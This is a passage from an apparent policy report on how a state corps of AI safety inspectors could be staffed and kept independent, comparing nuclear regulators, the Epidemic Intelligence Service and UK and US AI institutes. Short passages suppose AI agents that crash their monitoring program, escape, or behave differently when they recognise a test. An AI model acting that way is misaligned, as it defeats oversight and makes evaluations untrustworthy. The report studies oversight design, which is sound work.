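The corps also had people who could have helped. Francis Bach, one of France's leading machine learning researchers, is a Mines engineer who works at Inria, the national computer science institute. Another Mines engineer, Vincent Strubel, heads ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency. Some corps recruits prepare a doctorate there as their first post. Inria and ANSSI are both part of INESIA, so the old system supplied some of the expertise the new institute draws on. France might have found it harder to set up INESIA without these two bodies, though Britain built a larger institute by hiring researchers directly.

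Still, two features of the corps probably made France slower. Engineers' first posts follow the government's priorities, so few recruits will work on a danger that ministers ignore. The corps had also put few people into digital work. If 6 per cent of the 131 engineers who joined the four corps in 2020 went into digital posts, that would be about eight people for the whole state, and they would be needed in cybersecurity, public software and telecommunications before any went to AI evaluation.

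The easiest remedy would be to include two or three posts at INESIA in the next list of first postings and to reserve several of the doctoral places for people who have tested AI models. This would require a minister who thinks the subject is important, but not a new corps.

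## What specialist services in nuclear safety and epidemic control show

France's state engineers mostly built and bought technology for the government, whereas an AI safety official would mostly judge technology built by others. Several American and Japanese services are therefore a closer comparison. Naval Reactors runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and sets its safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power stations and posts resident inspectors at each of them. The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) trains people to investigate outbreaks for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011, so it has tried two designs.

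| | Naval Reactors | NRC resident inspectors | EIS | Japan before 2012 | Japan since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Interview with the director, for officers | Vacancy by vacancy | Yearly competition among scientists and health professionals | General civil-service recruitment | Own recruitment, plus transfers from ministries |
| Training | About a year, half of it on a working reactor | NRC courses, then an examining board | Two years of real investigations | Mostly on the job | Formal inspector qualifications |
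| Length of service | Typically five years for new officers, eight for the director | Up to ten years at one plant, with exceptions | Two years | Often two or three years in a post | Long careers, with limits on going back |
| Reporting line | Direct access to the secretaries of energy and of the Navy | NRC regional office | CDC team or local health department | Ministry that promoted nuclear power | Five independent commissioners |
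| Legal powers | Sets and enforces its own safety rules | Access to the whole plant; the NRC can order a shutdown | None of its own | Inspection and orders, through the ministry | Inspection, orders and refusal of a restart |
| Main result | No reactor accident, by the Navy's count | Fewer serious events since 2000, but a near-disaster in 2002 | About 90% of graduates stay in public health | Fukushima | First refusal of a restart in 2024 |

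### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, ran the programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He interviewed the thousands of officers who wanted to join, and was notorious for unsettling them with tricks such as a chair with shortened front legs. The director still interviews every officer candidate, after staff engineers have watched the candidate work through physics and mathematics problems. This differs from the Corps des Mines, which a Polytechnique student can enter on exam results alone.

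New officers spend about six months in a Navy classroom and another six learning to operate a reactor. Problems can still go undetected in strict schools. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years before a sailor reported it.

When Rickover retired, President Reagan set out the programme's structure in an executive order, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2023). The director must have experience in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years. The secretaries of the Navy and of energy can end the term early only if both agree. Congress put the order into law in 1984, so a later president cannot cancel it with another order. By contrast, the White House could remove the head of the American AI testing centre after four days.

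Turnover among directors of Naval Reactors is low. Admiral William Houston took over in January 2024, according to the U.S. Navy's *Secretary Del Toro Presides Over Naval Reactors Change of Command* (2024), and is only the eighth director in 75 years. One director did leave before his fixed eight-year term ended, in 2015, after about three years, to lead the whole Navy.

Naval Reactors also keeps its own representatives at shipyards, laboratories and training reactors. They report directly to headquarters, so a shipyard manager who is behind schedule cannot soften the reports. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 compared NASA with Naval Reactors and praised the Navy programme for having several routes for reporting problems and for insisting on hearing minority opinions. GAO reviewed the programme's shore facilities in 1991 and judged their environmental,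 health and safety practices adequate.

Unlike these assessments, the main safety claim comes from the Navy itself. At Houston's appointment, the head of the Navy said the programme had enabled over 800 reactor-years of safe operation in the previous eight years, the U.S. Navy reported. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so the Navy had roughly 100 reactors. Eight years is too short to show much. If each reactor had a 1 in 270 chance of an accident every year, a fleet of 100 would average one every two or three years, yet there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of none in 800 reactor-years. The full history of more than 7,000 reactor-years is much better evidence, because by the same reasoning it makes an annual accident rate above about 1 in 2,300 per reactor unlikely.

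The count also depends on what the Navy calls a reactor accident. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably burst, after which the reactor shut down and the crew could not restore power in time to surface. The Navy does not count the sinking as a reactor accident, although the shutdown probably contributed to it.

Naval Reactors designs and buys the reactors whose safety it regulates. This would be a conflict of interest for a civilian regulator. The arrangement may work in the Navy because the director answers for the same reactors for years, and because foreign ports would probably turn away American nuclear ships after an accident. A government could copy it for AI systems it owns, such as military ones. It would be a poor model for overseeing private companies, whose losses from an accident may be much smaller than the public's.

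### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The NRC oversees private owners, as an AI regulator would. It began posting inspectors at power stations as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and now has at least two at each plant and about 150 in all. Some served in the Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in industry and others came straight from college, the NRC says. They must pass an examination by a board of at least three people to qualify, and must take refresher courses every three years. Owners must give them an office and immediate access to the plant. Inspectors read the control room's logbooks, watch repairs and tests, and ask workers about their safety concerns.

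In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the lid for at least four years, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

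NRC inspectors had been at the plant the whole time and had seen many of the signs. Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. After the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a valve, it fell only to between 0.15 and 0.25. Workers had seldom needed to clean acid from the building's air coolers before late 1998, but they did so 28 times between then and May 2001. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust.

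A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector could not remember them. He told investigators that he would not have thought them important anyway, because he did not know what rust and boric acid together might mean.

The leakage never exceeded the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute, so nobody treated it as urgent. Regional officials routinely passed on only what they considered important, and no specialist who might have recognised the pattern heard about it. Caveats were lost in a similar way in the hospital example, but here nobody chose to leave out a warning, because nobody recognised the leakage as one. The regional office was also short of engineers and busy with plants that looked worse. The NRC rated Davis-Besse a good performer, and after introducing colour-coded ratings in 2000 it gave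 the plant only green, the best rating, until workers found the hole.

The NRC could have found the hole a little sooner. After cracks appeared in similar tubes at another plant, it asked owners of such reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy asked to wait until a shutdown already planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then accepted a compromise to shut it down in mid-February. GAO found that the staff had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant and had used rules meant for licence changes. The staff underestimated the risk, and even their estimate was higher than the NRC would generally accept.

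The NRC's inspector general said the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reported that the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised that finding. In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

Davis-Besse is therefore evidence that access and legal power are not enough. Inspectors were inside the plant every day, and the NRC could have shut it down. But it is a poor argument for removing inspectors, because an auditor who visited once a year would probably have seen less. The NRC responded by training inspectors more thoroughly and requiring more extensive examinations of reactor lids.

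An AI inspector could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a program that monitors a company's agents crashes every few days, so the engineers write a script to restart it automatically. An inspector might record this as routine maintenance, as the NRC did with the air coolers. Somebody who had investigated an escaped agent would ask whether an agent was causing the crashes. A corps could give inspectors experience of past failures and specialists to call about small oddities, including ones within the legal limits.

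### How long an inspector should stay

Inspectors who live near a plant for years may come to trust its managers too much. The NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. It also limits how long they may stay at one plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has repeatedly relaxed its limit on how long inspectors may stay at one site, from five years to seven in 1997 and to ten in September 2025. The NRC (1997) wrote that inspectors had become less experienced, that departures had risen in each of the previous four years and that it could not train replacements fast enough. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commission raised the limit to ten years because it still had trouble filling posts. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) explained that requiring inspectors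 to move at least every seven years made it harder to recruit and keep them.

Letting inspectors stay ten years instead of seven will help only modestly. If all 150 stayed as long as allowed, 15 would have to move each year instead of about 21. Seven of the NRC's resident offices had less than 90 per cent of their staff in 2025, though Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, called this an improvement on earlier years.

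The effect on objectivity is harder to judge. NRC staff thought other safeguards would reveal an inspector who had grown too close to a plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had found that the agency followed two inconsistent sets of guidance, one with a firm seven-year limit and one with exceptions, and warned that this could damage public trust. When the commission raised the limit, it told staff to study the effects on recruitment and retention but did not mention objectivity. The NRC could study that too by sending a visiting team to a sample of plants to check whether inspectors in their ninth year miss more problems than those in their second.

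A shorter limit would not have prevented the delay at Davis-Besse either, because the limit applies to inspectors who live near plants, and the people who agreed to the delay worked at headquarters.

The NRC is now reducing inspections as well. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) sets out a plan that, together with earlier changes, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent but keep two resident inspectors at every plant. The commission approved the plan in March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A typical site with two reactors had received about 2,012 hours a year, so a cut spread evenly across sites would leave roughly 1,250.

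King argued that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to serious damage had fallen by about 60 per cent over 25 years, and emergency reactor shutdowns had roughly halved. Inspectors' more serious findings had fallen by about 70 per cent since 2015 compared with the years before. The first two trends are good evidence, because an emergency shutdown happens whether or not an inspector is watching. The fall in findings is weaker evidence, because inspectors who miss problems also report fewer of them. The Davis-Besse plant, for example, had an excellent rating while its reactor lid was corroding.

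### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

Alexander Langmuir, the CDC's chief epidemiologist, founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) in 1951, during the Korean War, when the government feared a biological attack. He recruited young doctors and trained them mainly by sending them to investigate outbreaks. The service still trains recruits this way, although most are now scientists with doctorates. Officers serve for two years, in which they also analyse data, assess the systems that detect disease and publish their findings.

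According to the CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026), officers helped investigate problems as varied as a measles outbreak in Texas, severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama and guests' exposure to bats at a lodge in Wyoming. States normally invite the CDC, and the officers work under the state's authority. None of these officers could rely on federal powers to enter a clinic or seize records.

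The service also investigated a private company's product in 1955, when some children developed polio soon after vaccination. EIS officers helped collect and compare reports from across the country, and most of the early cases pointed to one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, whose vaccine contained live virus. This finding let the government resume vaccination with other companies' products. An AI incident service would likewise need to be able to tell a fault in one company's model from a fault shared by all companies' models.

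The EIS has trained 4,175 people. Its graduates make up more than a third of current state epidemiologists and 44 per cent of current state public health veterinarians. About 90 per cent of graduates continue in jobs related to public health. That looks far better than the record of American technology fellowships but, as with the CyberCorps scholarships, many recruits probably wanted this kind of career anyway. Public health employers also rarely have to compete with salaries like those at AI companies.

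The CDC's figures measure EIS officers' careers, not whether the officers stop outbreaks sooner than other investigators would. Someone could test this by comparing similar outbreaks in states with and without an officer. But states tend to ask for help with their worst outbreaks, so a simple comparison would make the service look less effective than it is.

Because EIS officers serve for only two years, nearly all of them are recent recruits, and a rule aimed at new employees could remove almost the entire service. This weakness became clear in February 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal workers still in their trial period. It warned EIS officers that they might lose their jobs and then apparently spared them, according to CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*.

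A hiring freeze then threatened the next class. Officers serve for two years and a new class arrives each summer, so missing one class would halve the service. CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reported that the health department granted an exemption. In October, during a government shutdown, EIS officers received dismissal notices that the administration soon withdrew. Fortune (2025) quoted an unnamed official who blamed a computer glitch. BioSpace's *Chaos at CDC Continues as Hundreds Fired, Rehired* reported that the CDC reversed about 700 layoffs that weekend and upheld about 600.

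The EIS survived, but it is getting smaller. It chose 47 officers from 340 applicants for the class of 2025, and 40 from 274 for the class of 2026. The number of physicians fell from 15 to 9. The EIS has produced 4,175 graduates since 1951, an average of about 56 a year, so the new class is almost 30 per cent smaller than average. Fear of dismissal may have put applicants off, though one year's fall could have other causes.

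Even a valuable short training service can depend on protection that its members' contracts don't provide. A government creating an AI version could exempt trainees by law from cuts aimed at recent recruits, and fund each class's full two years in advance.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2012 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Many of its officials were generalists who moved between regulation and other work every two or three years. An official who imposed an expensive safety rule might next work for the people who had opposed it. Engineers at the power companies stayed in the field for decades, so the regulators often knew less than the people they regulated.

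Toshiyuki Koganeya's career illustrates the system. He joined METI in 1994 after graduate study in science, and worked on energy policy, trade promotion and research. He moved into nuclear regulation soon after the accident and has stayed there since, according to the NRC's *Toshiyuki Koganeya*, which also mentions his year with the American regulator. A good scientific education alone did not keep officials like him in regulation, because the career system moved them between fields.

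On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut off power to its reactors' cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission of ten people, including a seismologist, two doctors, two lawyers and a journalist. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commission held 900 hours of hearings.

In July 2012 the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It concluded that NISA had suffered regulatory capture. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all its power, but the regulators did not make TEPCO act. NISA had also learned of emergency measures that the United States ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not tell the power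 companies about them. The commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

In beSpacific's *Report*, the commission attributed the root causes to organisations and rules rather than to any individual's competence. Rotating generalists through NISA left it with too little expertise, but even an expert might have hesitated to press TEPCO while working for a ministry that wanted more nuclear power. Training the same officials better would have fixed only part of the problem.

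Japan changed both the reporting line and the careers of its nuclear regulators. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened in September 2012, has five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent. It is attached to the environment ministry, but the minister cannot direct its safety decisions. In 2014 it absorbed a technical body with several hundred experts, so it no longer had to ask another organisation to analyse a reactor.

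Its founding law also contains what people in Japan call the "no-return rule", which bars staff from transferring back to bodies that promote nuclear energy. For the first five years the law allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases, and the government has not treated every METI post as forbidden. The rule also does not stop METI officials from joining the authority, and by 2022 former METI officials held its three most senior staff posts.

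The authority has been willing to make expensive decisions. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station, because of security failures, and the ban lasted more than two years. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first refusal under the new safety standards. NISA would probably have found such decisions much harder. But Japan also had those new standards and an angry public after 2011, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the no-return rule.

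When the authority reached its tenth anniversary, its second chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, said he had managed to resist regulatory capture but warned that things "could easily go backward", according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association.

A no-return rule would suit an AI corps poorly. Members would build careers by moving between ministries, and almost every ministry now wants to use or promote AI. If inspectors could never work for any of them, the corps would lose one of its main attractions and become more like an ordinary agency. A government could instead bar inspectors only from a narrow set of posts, such as those that award money to AI companies or have targets for AI adoption. It would also need enough senior safety posts elsewhere for inspectors to move into.

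### What does not transfer to AI

The nuclear services could examine whatever they needed to because the Navy owns its reactors and commercial power stations cannot operate without a licence from the regulator. American and British testers mostly rely on developers' consent to examine AI models, so even a corps of excellent officials in Washington would have to wait for companies to provide them. The EU AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models, but unlike the Navy, it did not build its expertise first.

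Nuclear inspectors also have more time to learn a plant. Davis-Besse began operating in the late 1970s, and an inspector who learned its layout in 1995 could still use that knowledge in 2000. An AI inspector who stayed with one company for ten years would get to know its managers and habits well, but would have to relearn its products many times. Long postings in AI would therefore carry much the same risk to objectivity as in nuclear power, but would build less lasting technical knowledge.

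An AI agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a leaking reactor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. Nuclear and medical investigators can usually check a measurement by repeating it, but an AI evaluator who repeats a test that the model recognises may get the same misleading result twice.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is where the experts learned their work. The Navy and the government's laboratories developed reactors before there was a commercial industry, and Rickover's programme directed the building of the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Navy veterans later took their training to power companies and the NRC. In AI, companies own the most capable systems and employ most of the people who understand them, so a government would start by learning from the firms it wanted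 to oversee. Its schools could not match Rickover's unless the government also ran AI systems about as capable as the companies' own.

The EIS is easier to copy because it recruits trained professionals and teaches them a method of investigation that still works when a new disease appears. An AI version could recruit 40 computer scientists, security engineers and biologists each year and place them in testing institutes and regulators. It would be similar to the one-year conversion course in the earlier timetable, but would add a second year and replace some of the teaching with real cases.

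The Epidemic Intelligence Service has plenty to investigate because outbreaks happen constantly and state laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases. An AI service with two classes of 40 trainees would need about 80 cases a year for each trainee to lead one investigation annually. California began requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents in 2026, but the United States has no general federal duty of this kind. If the government heard of only ten suitable incidents a year, trainees would spend most of their time on exercises. The government would therefore need to pass a reporting law before creating the service, or at least at the same time.

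### The services nobody studies

People recommend Naval Reactors and the EIS because both are still admired after more than seventy years, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose twenty governments each create a specialist service with a hard entry test and its own school, and four of them become famous. Someone who studies only those four will find hard tests and special schools every time, even if neither made any difference.

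The missing cases include the Soviet navy, which also owned its reactors and trained officers for them at its own schools, yet its submarines had serious reactor accidents in 1961, 1968 and 1985. Those accidents count against the idea that strict training is enough for safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission had outstanding scientists, but it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 partly for that reason. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress expert technical advice for more than two decades, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995, which shows that technical quality does not guarantee an agency's survival.

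A handful of admired services cannot show how much each of their features contributed. Rickover's programme had unusual recruits, long tenure, direct reporting and complete control of its equipment. A government that copied the recruitment interviews but not the control of equipment would not know in advance whether it had copied the important part.

Inspectors need the right to look, the knowledge to recognise a warning, and a superior able and willing to act on it. This is a safer lesson to draw because it comes from failures. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had access and could order a shutdown, but its inspectors did not understand what the rust meant. In Japan, regulators understood that a tsunami could cut off a nuclear plant's power but did not force TEPCO to prepare. A corps can supply the knowledge. Lawmakers would have to provide the access and the authority to stop an AI release, and neither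 would help much if the official holding that authority were afraid to use it.

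## Whether a corps would stay independent of industry and of politicians

An inspector who understands a warning and has the power to act on it may still not act, because she hopes to work for the company one day or fears a minister who wants the product on sale. Officials who feel neither pressure can still make the same mistakes if they all learned what counts as a danger at the same school. A corps would reduce some of these risks and increase others.

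### Two ways to win a job in industry

Economists have found signs that some officials who want to move to industry go easy on possible employers, while others become so good at finding faults that companies want to hire them.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, found leniency among patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom leave after a few years for the law firms that file patent applications. The study linked just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiner who decided each one and the firm that filed it, then used lists of registered patent practitioners to find out where examiners went next.

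Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, or roughly 8 to 12 extra grants for every 100 applications. The comparison accounts for how generous each examiner was in general and, in some versions, how often each firm's applications succeeded. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.

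An examiner might still approve more of a firm's applications and later join the firm simply because they admire its work. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. These were likely alternative employers, since job seekers usually care about location. Their grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the office did not, and the leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker inventions were being approved.

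Bank regulators look different. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former American regulators, covering 25 years. They compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders each federal agency issued in each state and year. When enforcement was strict, slightly more regulators left for private employers, and many more people joined the agencies. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Lucca and colleagues think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which people join an agency to learn complicated rules and leave when that knowledge is most valuable. Such officials have a reason to be strict, but also to make the rules more complicated than the public needs.

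The patent study is stronger evidence about individual behavior because it links each decision to a later employer. The bank study measures only total movements, so it would miss a few examiners who went easy on one bank, and Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". Still, diligence does seem to help regulators get hired in some fields. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hire its tougher prosecutors.

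Both effects would probably appear in AI safety, in different jobs. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill that developers pay for, so ambition should make testers more thorough. An official who decides whether an audit is good enough is more like a patent examiner, because the company mainly notices whether the official approved it. Patent examiners also have little supervision. Senior examiners must approve their juniors' decisions, but they are busy, the office rewards them for output, and they approve most cases with little scrutiny.

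A service obligation would only postpone the temptation to favour a future employer, because the corps's training would make officials more valuable to companies and everyone would know when they would be free to leave. In the earlier timetable, about 138 of the 769 officials, or 18 per cent, would be starting the last year of their obligation. A corps could move these officials to research, teaching or investigations of other firms. It could also require two officials to reach separate conclusions on every audit before seeing each other's, which would make a favour harder to arrange than it is at the patent office.

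### Traffic between the British government and AI companies

The UK's AI Security Institute needed people from industry to get started. It says its technical staff of over 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI until she joined the institute in 2023, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the institute, agreed to sell his shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies.

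An official who came from an AI company could bring its assumptions about safety research into government without owning shares or wanting another job in industry, and no rule on conflicts of interest would catch this. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the institute, became its chief scientist, and has since left to found a non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls having believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, which he now calls "a bad take". He thinks company safety teams choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink". His change of mind suggests that a few years outside a company can help officials question such assumptions.

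The best-documented moves from government to industry involve politicians and advisers more than testers. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. Sunak had to consult ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, as its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) shows. The committee let both men take the jobs but barred them from lobbying for two years.

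Matt Clifford's case caused more trouble. He had built the taskforce that became UK AISI, and in 2026 he took a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Anthropic was one of ARIA's suppliers, but the responsible department thought it was enough for him to stay out of decisions involving the company. Members of Parliament disagreed, and he gave up the chair within days, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper, but the appearance alone did damage. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI*, a hostile commentary, described such moves as a "soft" corruption of public life.

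None of these men was a career official, so a corps's service obligation would not have bound them. A government could train its inspectors well and still appoint a minister, adviser or agency chair who is about to join a company those inspectors oversee. The rules on outside jobs therefore have to cover the people above the corps as well as its members.

### Meta's million dollars

A company can also pay for officials while they work in government. In January 2026 Britain announced a group of AI fellows funded by $1 million from Meta through the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) lists five of them, four university academics and a data scientist at the Turing Institute. The fellows were to spend a year building tools for defence, transport, healthcare and policing,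 including one that helps councils decide which roads to repair first.

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, defended the scheme as a way to use "the homegrown talent we already have" to improve public services. The government also said that public bodies could run the tools without relying on closed commercial systems, according to Reuters' *Britain announces Meta-backed AI team to upgrade public services*. Meta had promised that the government would own what the fellows built. Meta (2025) similarly argued when it announced the grant that open-source AI would free the government from relying on foreign companies' closed systems.

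This defence is reasonable for these fellows, who build software, do not appear to inspect Meta, and receive the money through another institution. Meta still benefits, because it said the fellows would use models like its own Llama, and a department that has built its tools around one family of models may find it awkward to switch. The same arrangement would be indefensible for safety officials. It would also be unnecessary, since $1 million is little more than 1 per cent of the annual budget that the Associated Press's comparison implies for UK AISI.

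A larger conflict of interest in the announcement attracted less attention. The science department was also working with Anthropic on an AI assistant for job-seekers while it housed UK AISI, which tests Anthropic's models. A department in that position has a reason to want its partner's models to test well, even if every tester is scrupulous. At a minimum, the officials responsible for such a partnership should not control the testers' budget or promotions.

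### What happened to 18F and CISA

Political leaders can disable a technical body in a weekend, while a company might need years to do so. On 1 March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 engineers and designers who built and repaired digital services for other agencies. Its staff learned overnight that the agency considered their work non-critical, and lost access to their computers. The agency could close 18F without an act of Congress because it had created the team without one in 2014.

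Congress created CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by law in 2018. The agency survived Trump's return to office, but then lost about a third of its staff, more than 1,000 people. Many accepted offers to resign or retire early. The same administration began rebuilding the agency in 2026, and had to obtain security clearances for new recruits to replace people who already held them.

Other officials could become easier to dismiss. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule, effective in March, that creates a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career posts that influence policy. OPM expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, roughly 2 per cent of the federal workforce. Anyone whose post moves into the category loses the usual dismissal procedures and the right to appeal to the independent board that hears such cases. The president must order the transfer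 of particular posts before anyone is affected. OPM says agencies may not use the rule to punish people for their politics, and unions have challenged it in court.

This rule would probably not cover an evaluator who only runs tests, but it might well cover an official who explains the results to ministers or drafts reporting requirements. The people who report findings to the government could therefore have the least protection.

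Corps status would have helped the 18F staff somewhat. They would have kept their rank and salary while a central office found them other posts, and the government would have kept their skills, though the team would still have disappeared. Corps status would have done less for CISA, since rank does not stop a worried official from accepting a buyout. A service obligation might have kept some people from leaving, but a government that wanted them gone could have waived it.

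A corps could make it easier for politicians to interfere by reassigning staff. In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ordered some CISA employees to move to immigration agencies or risk losing their jobs, Bloomberg reported. If a corps had a central power to move its members, a hostile government could do the same to them in every ministry. Members would need a right to refuse transfers outside their field, and the office that places them should answer to a board whose members' terms do not all end when the government changes.

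Ministers can also change a body's work through their control of its funding. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, told the Turing Institute to concentrate on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. The institute, a charity that depends heavily on public funding, later closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. Some of them may have been due to end anyway. But even if a corps's staff were protected from dismissal, a minister could similarly end their work on AI safety by no longer paying for the computers it requires.

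### The case for political control

Voters can remove a minister but not an official. A government elected on a promise to bring AI into hospitals quickly should not have to wait for a corps that dislikes the idea, and officials who know more than the minister can easily obstruct a policy by asking for further tests. Defenders of Schedule Policy/Career make this argument about officials in general, saying that people who influence policy should answer to the elected president. The argument is especially strong against a corps, because its members would be hard to dismiss and would know one another well.

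The argument holds for decisions but not for measurements. If a model's safeguards fail in 5 per cent of tests, an elected minister should decide whether the benefits justify that risk, but should have no influence over the figure itself. The two overlap in practice, because choosing which dangers to test for is partly political.

A corps could borrow a procedure from Britain. When the official who runs a department thinks a spending decision is improper or poor value, the official can ask the minister for a written direction. The official must then obey it, and the government normally publishes it. An AI version would let a minister overrule the corps on whether to buy, permit or delay a system, provided the minister did so in writing and left the test result unchanged. Elected leaders would keep their authority, and voters could see when they had overruled the corps.

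The government should have to publish any order to stop releasing assessments, along with its reasons, so that outsiders could object at once. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said officials told the American testing centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

### Who decides what AI safety means

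Some researchers use "AI safety" mainly for catastrophes, such as engineered pathogens or systems that escape human control. Others think the most urgent dangers come from software already in use that discriminates against job applicants or wrongly stops people's benefits. Security officials worry about foreign spies and hackers, and some politicians see the subject as a pretext for censorship or for slowing down industry. A school for the corps has to give some of these concerns more teaching time than others.

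British ministers have already changed the remit of their AI institute once, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Hogarth insisted that security had been the focus from the start, but the institute had also worked on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in systems for transport and the emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such subjects. The institute later took an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI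 chief as interim director*.

The institute could change direction quickly because it hires for particular projects. A corps that had spent five years selecting and teaching people under the old definition would find this harder. It would therefore be slower to adopt a minister's mistake, but also slower to correct one made by its school.

The entry examination could entrench one view even if nobody intended it, because the people it selects would eventually write it. Suppose equal numbers of equally able candidates come from two backgrounds, one in biological risks and the other in discrimination by automated systems. Marks in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the choice of questions gives the biologists an average advantage of 5 points. The biologists would get about 67 per cent of the places if the corps took the top 20 per cent of candidates, and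 about 74 per cent if it took only the top 5 per cent. A more selective corps would therefore have a more lopsided intake.

Washington has already had a similar dispute. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritises catastrophic risks from AI. Critics said the fellows drew lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias. They also suspected that the licensing rules some people in this network favoured would protect leading developers from smaller rivals, and pointed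 to Open Philanthropy's ties with OpenAI and Anthropic.

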